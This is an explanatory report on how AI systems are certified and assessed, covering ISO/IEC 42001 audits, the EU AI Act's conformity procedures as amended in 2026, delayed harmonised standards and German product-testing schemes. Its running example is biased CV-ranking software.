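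But a woman who should have been 10th on the list is now 45th, and the supermarket's recruiter stops reading at 20.

The auditors must determine whether the management system is effective and whether the firm has identified the controls it needs, so they could object if it had forgotten about discrimination altogether. They could also ask how the firm arrived at 40. But they have to record a nonconformity against a specific requirement, and the standard sets no limit that would make 40 too many. To challenge the number, they would have to argue that the firm's reasoning about risk was inadequate, which is harder to do with a paying client than pointing out a missing signature.

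The same could happen with accuracy. If the firm's only performance objective is that customers renew their contracts, it can meet that objective with a ranking that is little better than chance, at least until customers notice. Dishonest firms are a bigger problem, because auditors rely on the records they see. The French breast-implant maker PIP, for example, kept its quality certificate while using unapproved silicone.

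*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) provides some evidence that reviewing documents alone can miss faults. The researchers rebuilt the emotion-recognition model behind an art installation, a film whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expression, and assessed it with a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The original training and test data contained too little information about race and age to assess fairness properly. When the researchers ran technical tests while improving the model, they found problems that reading about it had not revealed, in its documentation, its testing and the consistency of its performance. The study covers one small system, assessed by its own developers on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, so it can't show how often audits miss such faults.

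Autischer and colleagues also point out that a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI law. This is still true even though CEN adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, as recorded in the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The European standards organisations have a separate project, EN 18286, for the quality management that the law requires.

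### The case for certifying processes

A product test soon goes out of date if the firm retrains its model every month, and the laboratory that ran the test has no reason to know about the retraining. An organisation that meets ISO/IEC 42001 has to plan its changes, keep monitoring its systems and act on what it finds.

Suppose a rejected applicant complains in June that the software penalises gaps in employment. In a firm without working procedures, the message may sit in the sales team's inbox. In a firm that follows the standard, someone is responsible for it, reruns the tests, finds that the May update caused the problem and checks whether other customers received it. At the next surveillance audit, the certifier must look at how the firm handles complaints and changes. A single product test does not provide for any of this follow-up, even if it measured bias perfectly on the day.

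This is a good argument, and may be the best one available for software that changes constantly. But it depends on the firm wanting to find its own faults, because the auditor comes once a year and the model may change every week. It also helps the supermarket less than it helps the firm. The supermarket asked whether the ranking is fair now, and learns only that someone will probably deal with a problem after it appears.

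It makes sense to certify both the organisation and its AI product, and the rules allow this. According to ISO/IEC 42006, a product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks. The main gap is the lack of an agreed method for certifying the product, although Germany and Singapore have piloted tests of AI products.

### ISO/IEC 42007 and certificates for the systems themselves

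ISO and the IEC are preparing guidance for that product half. ISO/IEC 42007 will advise anyone who wants to set up a certification scheme for AI systems, such as a regulator, a trade association or a large buyer. The ten-person firm will not be able to get its software certified to ISO/IEC 42007, because the document is a guide to designing schemes. The firm could apply to a scheme whose owner had followed the guidance.

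An early working draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), gives an idea of the approach, though the text has since changed. The scheme's owner would first specify the system, intended use and life-cycle stages that the certificate covers, then choose which properties to assess from a list of 25, including accuracy, robustness, truthfulness, and bias and fairness. One early commenter objected that evaluating a system for every property would take too long. The drafters replied that scheme owners would probably choose only a few, and that a property would have to be measurable to stay on the list.

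The draft also proposed "joint certification", which combines a product certificate with one to ISO/IEC 42001, and the experts disagreed about it. Supporters thought the combination gave the strongest grounds for trust. Others saw no need for a new label, because many product schemes already cover the maker's management. A third group wanted to focus on the AI system alone, because an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, which "may fall short of the level that some stakeholders would expect or accept". The ranking software with its 40-place allowance illustrates this concern.

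In 2024, the drafters wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" under the heading about patches and changes to a certified system, and asked how much a system could change before it needed a new assessment.

National standards bodies began considering a committee draft of the guide in November 2025, according to ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — High-level framework and guidance* (2025). A Draft International Standard followed in August 2026, and DIN's *Information technology* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the end of the German public comment period. DAkkS, whose staff lead the project, expects publication in late 2027. Until then, anyone who designs a certificate for an AI product has to decide which properties to certify, how to test them and how to treat updates without an agreed international guide.

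## The EU AI Act: which AI systems need an outside assessor

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require makers of AI systems it calls high-risk to show before sale that their products meet its requirements. These cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. But there is not yet an agreed method for certifying AI products. Article 43 determines who checks that a system meets the requirements, and for most high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants, the maker does this alone.

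The requirements don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to hiring software from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were both late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

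### Which systems are high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Other systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, and the product needs an outside assessment under its own law, as lifts and many medical devices do. Systems in neither group do not need a conformity assessment.

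The ranking software is on the list because Annex III names systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. It stays on the list even if a recruiter is involved in the decision, whereas in South Korea its status depends largely on that involvement. The Act exempts a listed system that has no material influence on decisions, such as one that performs a narrow procedural task. A program that only converts CVs into a common layout might qualify, but one that decides which 20 of 400 applicants a recruiter sees first hardly could. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people.

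### The ranking software: the firm checks itself

Annex VI describes internal control. The ten-person firm first checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data, complaints and so on) meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the software complies. Finally, it checks that how it developed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match that documentation.

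If the firm is satisfied, it still has three formalities to complete, which *EU AI Act conformity assessment* sets out. The firm signs a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years, puts the CE marking on the product, and registers the system in an EU database. If a notified body took part, its identification number goes beside the CE marking. If the supermarket chain sees a CE marking without a number on ranking software, it can therefore tell that the firm assessed its own product. A voluntary certificate would not add a number, because the certifier would not be acting as a notified body.

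Authorities can still investigate the software once it is on the market. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires only a single assessment of the quality system, without the repeated outside audits that the stricter procedure requires. They also warn providers that the CE marking does not protect them against product liability claims.

### Face recognition: a choice that depends on standards

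Software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned fans performs remote biometric identification. This use is also listed in Annex III, but the rules for biometrics are stricter.

The company may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Under the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the company needs an outside assessment if it has applied the standard only in part, if it has not applied common specifications that exist, or if neither standards nor specifications are available. If the EU published a standard with a restriction, the company needs an outside assessment of the restricted part.

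Because the standards are late, the hiring firm assesses itself against broadly worded legal requirements with little technical guidance, while the face-recognition company has to go to a notified body.

Under Annex VII the company can choose any notified body designated for its kind of system. The body assesses the company's quality management system and then the product's technical documentation. It can access the data used for training and testing, ask for more tests, and run tests itself if the company's are not good enough. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have failed. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the company must retrain the system before it applies again. After approval, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and can test the product again.

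This goes well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which need not include any test of the software. It would also be a fairly good way to answer the supermarket chain's questions about ranking software, but the Act reserves it for other systems.

When the customer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. This avoids the conflict of interest of an assessor with a paying client, but it means that one public body judges a system that another wants to use.

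Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment if the company built the stadium software on its own general-purpose AI model. The Commission must assign the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf, and can immediately take it away from one that does it badly. The company still pays the notified body directly.

### AI inside products that already have their own law

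A gas cooker sold in the EU must be assessed by an outside body, called a notified body. If a manufacturer adds an AI system that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out, that system is high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs this assessment. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the gas-appliance law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. This replaces the procedure in Annex VI and the full procedure in Annex VII.

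The idea was to spare manufacturers from having two assessments of one product. To find out what it means in practice, Jacobs and colleagues, all four of whom work for the German accreditation body, mapped the procedures in the product laws concerned. They found that it works badly in several places. (Their employer accredits assessors, so one would expect them to favour outside assessment, but most of their points rest on the wording of the laws.)

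One problem is that the Act classifies an AI system's risk by the risk of the product it is part of. Ordinary sunglasses are in the lowest category of protective equipment, which the maker assesses alone. If an AI system that controls the tint turned the lenses black while the wearer was driving, the result could be fatal, but the system would not count as high-risk, because sunglasses don't need an outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues object that adding AI can itself make a product more dangerous, and that the legislators who wrote the older product laws mostly didn't have AI in mind. According to recital 64 of the Act, AI may bring risks that those laws do not address.

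Custom-made medical devices are the most serious case. Software made to order for a patient might inform diagnoses in which an error could kill. The medical-device law puts such software in its highest risk class, but it requires outside assessment of custom-made devices only if they are implants in that class. The AI in the software therefore falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category, so the Act's requirements on data, oversight and accuracy don't apply to it either. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably didn't intend this and call for an urgent correction.

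The 2026 amendment did not make that correction and instead narrowed the category slightly. AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control, with no safety aspect, is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a product needs an outside assessor only because it might interfere with radio signals, that requirement no longer makes its AI high-risk.

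### The missing audits, and how the amendment restored them

The mapping study's other main criticism is that, under the original AI Act, several product procedures did not require anyone to audit how the manufacturer deals with unexpected behaviour. The cooker manufacturer, for example, can choose a procedure in which a notified body examines a specimen and the products are later checked at random intervals. This makes sense for cookers, which should all be the same if the factory is working properly. But an AI system may change as it learns, or react to an unusual situation in a way that examining a specimen did not reveal, so the manufacturer's response matters a great deal.

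In November 2025 the Commission proposed to require an audit of the quality system for every high-risk AI system in these products. But the same proposal would delete the clause that requires notified bodies to examine the AI's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite weakness, because under product procedures based only on quality assurance, an assessor could audit the organisation without testing or inspecting the AI.

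The final law requires both. Alongside the product's own procedure, the European Parliament and Council kept the rules on examining data, running tests and obtaining access to the model, and added assessment and surveillance of the quality system. The mapping study predates the final text, so it is out of date on this point, but its criticism of how the Act classifies AI in products still stands.

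Some high-risk products will still reach the market without an outside assessor. Certain product laws, including those on toys and some boats, let the manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A strict reading of the original Act might have treated AI in such products as not high-risk, because the manufacturer could avoid an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued that the product should be classified as if the manufacturer had not used the standards. The amended text seems to support them. It treats these products as high-risk but still lets the manufacturer do its own assessment if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

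The amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's assessment rules. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery law requires outside assessment of machines whose safety functions depend on self-evolving machine learning. Jacobs and colleagues regarded this requirement as a partial remedy for the classification problem.

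The main routes for the remaining systems are these:

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking software and other listed uses outside biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
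| Any other biometric system | Annex VII | Notified body, or a public authority for police, migration and EU uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI as a safety component of a regulated product such as a gas cooker | The product's own procedure, plus checks from Annex VII | Notified body, unless the product law allows self-assessment with standards | 2 August 2028 |

A system that belongs in both groups, such as a medical device that recognises emotions, follows the product's procedure.

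### Updates, and software already on sale

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty applies even if the only customer already has the system and goes on using it.

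Suppose the ten-person firm retrains its model every month, and its first assessment described the retraining and how far the results may vary. Routine retraining is probably not a substantial modification. If the firm switches to another supplier's underlying model and the rankings shift, that change probably is a substantial modification. If the firm starts selling the software for choosing which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed and the firm has to assess the software again.

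The definition gives providers a reason to plan ahead, which is sensible, but also to plan very broadly. The hiring firm could list every change it might make and avoid reassessment for years. A notified body would see the stadium company's list and could object, but nobody outside the hiring firm has to read its list before the software goes on sale. Whether providers can use broad lists to avoid reassessment will depend largely on how the European Commission's planned guidelines on substantial modification treat such lists.

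If software is already on the market when the rules begin, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. If the firm sells its first copy in November 2027, the supermarket chain could buy the same version in 2029 without the firm ever having carried out the assessment. This exemption ends in August 2030 for software intended for public authorities.

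This exemption could last a long time for a product that rarely changes. It will probably be shorter for ranking software, although it is unclear whether retraining an unchanged design on new data counts as a significant change. Either way, a firm that is nearly ready to launch has a reason to do so before December 2027.

### How an assessor becomes a notified body

Each member state appoints a notifying authority to designate and monitor notified bodies. To become a notified body, a certification company applies to that authority and shows that it is competent, independent and impartial. Accreditation is the preferred proof but isn't required. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it isn't.

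Each notified body is designated only for certain kinds of AI. The 2026 amendment introduced codes to identify them, some for the use or product and others for the technology. To assess the stadium software, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and presumably the one for systems that process images and video. "Agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, comes under a code for emerging technologies. Hiring has no code because notified bodies have no role there.

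*EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026), a report by European Accreditation, names ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as the preferred accreditation standard for Annex VII. The association's experts considered it the best fit because the notified body both audits the quality system and assesses technical documentation, which is a product certifier's work. ISO/IEC 17065 also covers testing, by requiring certifiers to meet the relevant parts of the laboratory standard. A body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, would not have shown that it can assess a face-recognition system.

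European Accreditation chooses one standard per procedure because otherwise assessors in different countries would face different requirements for the same work. Some would have lower costs than others, and their accreditations would be hard to compare. Jacobs and colleagues note that the preferred standards are not legally binding. National accreditation bodies must still follow them unless the notifying authority has published a different choice.

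Medical devices are an exception because their notified bodies do not rely on accreditation to prove their competence. These bodies are also the most likely to run short of time.

### Whether there will be enough notified bodies

When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it listed delays in designating authorities and assessors among the obstacles to applying the Act. Notified bodies for medical devices had raised the same problem. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies, and that AI-enabled devices could be delayed. A manufacturer whose notified body lacks the right designation may have to wait or find another, even if its device is ready.

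Besides the later deadlines, the amendment deals with this in two ways. First, a certifier can make a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law if the product law provides for a joint procedure, and a body designated under several product laws needs to apply under the AI Act only once. Second, existing notified bodies may assess the AI in products within their field in the meantime, if the authorities have already checked them against certain rules on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for their own AI Act designation within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force, by late January 2028.

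According to a recital, the interim power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the rules for products begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying, and an article prevails over a recital, but a cautious notified body will probably want its designation well before August 2028.

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated under the AI Act by December 2026. Designations are listed in NANDO, the Commission's online database of notified bodies, which a provider can check before planning a launch. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which tracks how countries are applying the Act, was still collecting information on which national authorities they had appointed. The number of designated bodies makes no difference to the hiring firm, but it matters a lot to the stadium company. If the standards are incomplete, the stadium company cannot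 sell a new system after December 2027 unless a notified body has assessed it.

### The argument for leaving hiring software to its maker

*Recital 125*, a page from the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the legislators' reasons for limiting outside assessment of high-risk AI "at least in an initial phase". They accept that such assessment is important, but note that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety and that the risks from AI are different in nature.

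This worry is reasonable. Experience in checking cookers for gas leaks doesn't teach an assessor to judge whether a ranking is unfair to women. Without an agreed measure of bias, two notified bodies might also contradict each other about the same software.

However, this argument fits poorly with the rules for biometrics, which make an outside assessor compulsory when standards are missing. For hiring software, certifiers' lack of experience is the reason for not requiring one, although they have hardly more experience of judging face recognition. One could defend the difference because mistakes in face recognition may be more serious, and there may be fewer such systems for a small number of assessors to check. But a person whom software wrongly rejects for every job in a region also suffers serious harm, and is less likely to find out.

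The initial phase also seems unlikely to end by itself. Certifiers learn to assess hiring software by doing it, but the Act doesn't require outside assessment of this software, so they can only get experience from firms that volunteer.

The Commission can change this rule without a new law. It can move any of the listed uses outside biometrics to all or part of the Annex VII procedure, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This power lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Because of the postponement, the Commission will by then have only about twenty months of experience with companies assessing their own hiring systems.

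## The EU's technical standards for AI and the effects of their delay

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it doesn't define that level or explain how to measure it. A firm that assesses its own software needs this kind of detail, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply it. The European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Firms don't have to use them, but if a firm's system follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

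By December 2026 the Commission had apparently cited only one standard for the AI Act, on quality management. It had wanted the full set of standards by August 2025.

### From the Commission's request to a draft

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. The final text differed from the proposal, and in September 2024 the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission therefore replaced the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613. The new request covers risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It set an unrealistic deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision.

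CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 drafts the standards with experts from the national standards bodies. Much of the work concerns exact wording. As Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. If a standard said that providers "should" test every release for bias, a provider could leave a release untested and still claim to follow the standard.

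M/613 also requires each standard to have an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements it leaves out. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the matches. They matter because a standard gives no presumption of conformity with a requirement it doesn't cover.

### From public enquiry to citation

The quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed every step. The public could comment on the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). The national standards bodies' formal vote closed on 11 June (iTeh Standards, online standards catalogue). In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard had been published. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12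 July and the Commission's citation to 14 October.

A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference is cited in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and cannot decide what satisfies EU law, so the Commission must first assess whether their text meets its request. It can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with restrictions. In a July 2026 decision on standards for digital product passports, the European Commission (2026) counted the presumption from the day the reference appears in the Journal. A firm that followed EN 18286 in September 2026 gained the presumption only when the standard was cited in October, however good its quality system already was.

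### What the presumption changes in a dispute

Suppose that in 2028 a national authority doubts whether the firm's quality system is good enough. If the firm designed the system from scratch, it has to defend each choice. If it followed EN 18286, it can point to the standard, and the authority has to explain what is wrong. Bisconti and Galisai say that following the standard shifts the burden of evidence, though the firm still has a duty to comply.

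The authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the firm didn't follow the standard, for example because nobody kept the incident log that the firm's procedures describe. It can also point to a legal requirement that the standard doesn't cover, or investigate and find that the system breaks the law even though the firm followed every clause. If the standard itself is at fault, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. Other firms that relied on the standard would then also lose some or all of their protection.

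EN 18286 covers how the firm works, so it creates no presumption that the ranking of applicants is accurate or fair. A rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, where the AI Act's presumption does not apply.

Even for quality management, the legal basis for the presumption is slightly unclear. M/613 describes the Act's presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Before the standard was published, Smith wrote only that it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for that article. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, refers to a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17, which suggests that the legislators think a standard can create one.

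### The standards in December 2026

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the main drafts as they stood in early 2026. Catalogue entries from the German standards body DIN (2026) and from iTeh Standards (*prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*) give later dates for three of them.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
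| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026, publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Sent to enquiry in May 2026, publication forecast for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Working draft in early 2026 |
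| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft in early 2026 |
| Conformity assessment standard | How to carry out the assessments | In preparation |

The ranking firm most needs the standards on bias, data and accuracy, and these were among the least advanced.

EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If prEN 18229-1 comes out at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, the Commission will cite it around the beginning of September. The firm would then have three months to adapt its logs and its recruiters' screens before the rules apply. It could start earlier by working from the draft, but might have to redo some of the work. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

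The delay also affects makers of toys and similar products with high-risk AI. They can avoid assessment by a notified body only if standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements, so a quality management standard alone is not enough.

The amendment adds to the standards organisations' work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These would save firms from duplicate testing and paperwork, but they are supposed to build on AI standards cited by the Commission, and most of those don't exist yet.

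### Why AI is hard to standardise

A standard for gas cookers works because two competent laboratories measuring the same leak should get nearly the same result. Consistent results are harder to get from AI. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. The ranking software might place an applicant 12th on Monday and 19th on Tuesday. Engineers can often prevent this in a laboratory by keeping the random elements and software versions constant, but the results may still vary in the product customers use.

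They suggest that laboratories should look for stable measurements instead of identical outputs. Individual applicants' results could then vary a little between test runs, as long as the average gap between men and women stayed within stated limits in every run. This seems workable, though the standard must specify how many CVs to use and how much variation to allow.

Training data are another difficulty, because the firm may have bought old CVs from a supplier that kept poor records of their origin. A standard that ignored training data would miss a common source of bias, but requiring complete control over all of it would exclude many small firms. Bisconti and Galisai would require more evidence where the possible harm is greater.

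Methods for testing AI systems are also immature. A model that does well on one dataset can do much worse on a slightly different one, and a single score gives little information about bias.

Finally, the harm depends on use. A ranking error matters much more if the recruiter stops after 20 CVs than if she reads all 400. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set meaningful limits for every sector, since a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods and records, and separate documents setting limits for particular sectors. M/613 allows specifications for particular sectors but does not ask for one on hiring.

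### A required process or a pass mark

The draft standard on risk management lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, it requires them to set objective criteria for this decision but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

For the ranking software, a process requirement might require the firm to set a limit on the gap between men and women with identical CVs, justify it, test every release and correct any that fails. With a limit of 40 places and a measured gap of 35, the firm could probably meet the testing part. A pass mark might instead limit the average gap to five places in a list of 400. The firm would fail, and the supermarket chain wouldn't need to read its reasoning.

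The pass mark is more useful to the chain, but it is hard to write well. A difference of five places matters a lot around the 20th position and very little around the 300th. A firm could also pass a test based on averages by favouring men at the top of the list and women at the bottom. A better rule might compare how many men and women reach the top 20, but it would miss problems further down the list that affect an employer who reads the top 50.

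M/613 calls for "objectively verifiable criteria", where applicable, and requires standards to make providers select, declare and reliably measure their own accuracy metrics. The standards have to set metrics and levels for particular systems only "where justified". Declared results would at least let a buyer compare two vendors that happened to choose the same metric. For hiring, a pass mark seems justified for the most basic test, which changes only the name on the CV, because a different name is no good reason for the ranking to move much. Broader measures of fairness probably aren't ready for a pass mark.

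### Why the existing ISO standards were not enough

European standards often copy international ones, and M/613 allows this if the ISO or IEC text fits the Act's definitions, aims and duties. According to Smith, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, did not fully fit them.

BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares the duties in Article 17 of the Act with ISO/IEC 42001 and the general quality standard ISO 9001. Neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. The Act also requires design checks and tests for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes and lets the organisation choose its controls. If software that ranks applicants put everyone over 50 at the bottom of the list for a week, a firm following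 ISO/IEC 42001 would have to find and correct the cause. The European standard EN 18286 also covers reporting such an incident to the authorities, if it is serious enough.

The purposes differ too. Under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation largely sets its own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. DIN accordingly says the European risk management draft is not intended for risks faced by organisations.

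SGS's *EN 18286* (2026) calls EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 "highly complementary". The two standards do overlap, but SGS is a certifier that sells services for both. Bisconti and Galisai favor reusing clauses from international standards wherever possible, because otherwise a firm that sells worldwide has to satisfy two sets of rules for the same work.

### Who writes the standards

Critics object that standards committees can end up deciding questions that are not technical, such as whether an AI system may rank women 40 places below otherwise identical men. These decisions are then made outside parliament, with company experts doing much of the drafting. A large software company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, but an organisation that helps unemployed people usually can't. European trade union and consumer organisations can take part, but only the national standards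 bodies vote.

The rush to finish has strengthened this objection. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to form small drafting groups of "already active experts", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). People who had lacked the time or money to take part before were unlikely to get into these groups. The board also allowed drafts to be published without a formal vote if the result of the public enquiry was positive. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts.

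CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends the decision as exceptional and temporary, and stresses that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. EN 18286 had its formal vote, but if that vote is skipped for a standard, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version. A disability group might point out that a bias test ignores career breaks caused by illness, and the first edition could still be published unchanged.

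Defenders of the system reply that Parliament has already set the legal requirements and that few legislators could write a test procedure for a neural network. They also point out that firms may use another method and that the Commission checks each standard before citing it. M/613 requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and to report every three months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. It also calls for public authorities to participate at every stage. The consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

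These replies are good reasons to keep technical committees. They are less convincing as reasons to let committees make value judgements, since taking part does not give consumer groups a vote, and a ten-person firm will rarely pay to develop and defend an alternative to a cited standard. The risk management draft avoids the most obvious problem because the committee doesn't decide how much discrimination is acceptable, but it leaves that decision to the company selling the software, which is not much more democratic.

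Outsiders may also have to pay to read the standards. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the draft standard on risk management. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, and M/613 acknowledges that people may request access to the harmonised standards for AI.

### The objection from world trade law

An AI provider in Seoul that already follows ISO standards may have to do more work to sell in the EU. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits such burdens. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (고 [Ko], 2026) examines the EU AI Act's assessment rules under that agreement. Ko is a Korean trade official writing in a personal capacity.

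Article 5.1.2 of the agreement says that assessment procedures may not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence in a product. Ko thinks that requiring a new assessment after minor updates could break this rule, while requiring too few assessments would not give the importing country enough confidence. In 2022 China complained at the WTO that machine learning could not realistically meet the draft AI Act's requirement that datasets be "free of errors and complete". The final Act adds "to the best extent possible", which addresses much of that complaint, though Ko still considers the requirement potentially excessive.

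Article 5.4 requires countries to base their assessment procedures on relevant international guides, unless these are inappropriate. Ko sees a possible conflict if the EU rejects ISO or IEC standards as too weak on fundamental rights and imposes its own common specifications instead. That conflict is still hypothetical, and the EU can argue that a guide that omits legal duties is inappropriate. It also already prefers an international standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for accrediting many of its assessors. The objection is also weak for ranking software, because its maker can assess it without paying a European body.

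The agreement may not cover the ranking software. It was written for physical goods, and software that customers use over the internet may count as a service, which falls under a separate WTO treaty. Ko therefore blames the friction mainly on trade rules that are about thirty years old and assume a product stays the same after testing, and argues for reforming those rules.

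## Testing AI products: trials in Germany and Singapore

The European standards on accuracy and bias are still drafts, but some certifiers and testing firms have started to assess AI products without them. Germany's TÜV companies, independent firms that inspect products such as cars and lifts, will offer a joint voluntary certificate for AI systems from 2027. Singapore has been pairing companies that use AI with specialist testers since 2025. Both schemes assess the product itself, so they come closer than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to answering the supermarket chain's questions about the software that ranks its applicants.

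### The joint TÜV certificate

TÜV-Verband, the companies' association, announced on 26 November 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that the programme would begin regular operation in 2027. In *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, published in September, it had promised certificates slightly earlier, from the end of 2026. The programme is meant to let a company prove which quality and safety requirements its AI system meets in the setting where people use it.

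The TÜV programme has three assessments, which a company can choose separately (Hesse 2026, *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*). "AI Core Check" covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. In "AI Risk Coverage", assessors look at the risks of a particular use and check how the provider limits them by reviewing documents and visiting the site. "AI Assurance" adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system handles unexpected inputs.

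The ten-person firm couldn't use the Core Check, because the EU AI Act lists hiring software as high-risk. AI Risk Coverage would be a kind of audit, covering one product in one use rather than the whole firm. Only AI Assurance would have someone outside the firm run the software and record what it does. The chain should prefer AI Assurance, but it would still have to ask which properties the testers selected, because software can handle a CV in a strange file format and still rank women too low.

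The pilot's three partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg state police, and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" is German for nursing care). According to Hesse, their experience will help shape the final criteria, so these were apparently not yet settled in late November. Three volunteers are enough to find out whether the assessors' questions make sense and how long the work takes, but far too few to establish whether certified systems make fewer mistakes than uncertified ones.

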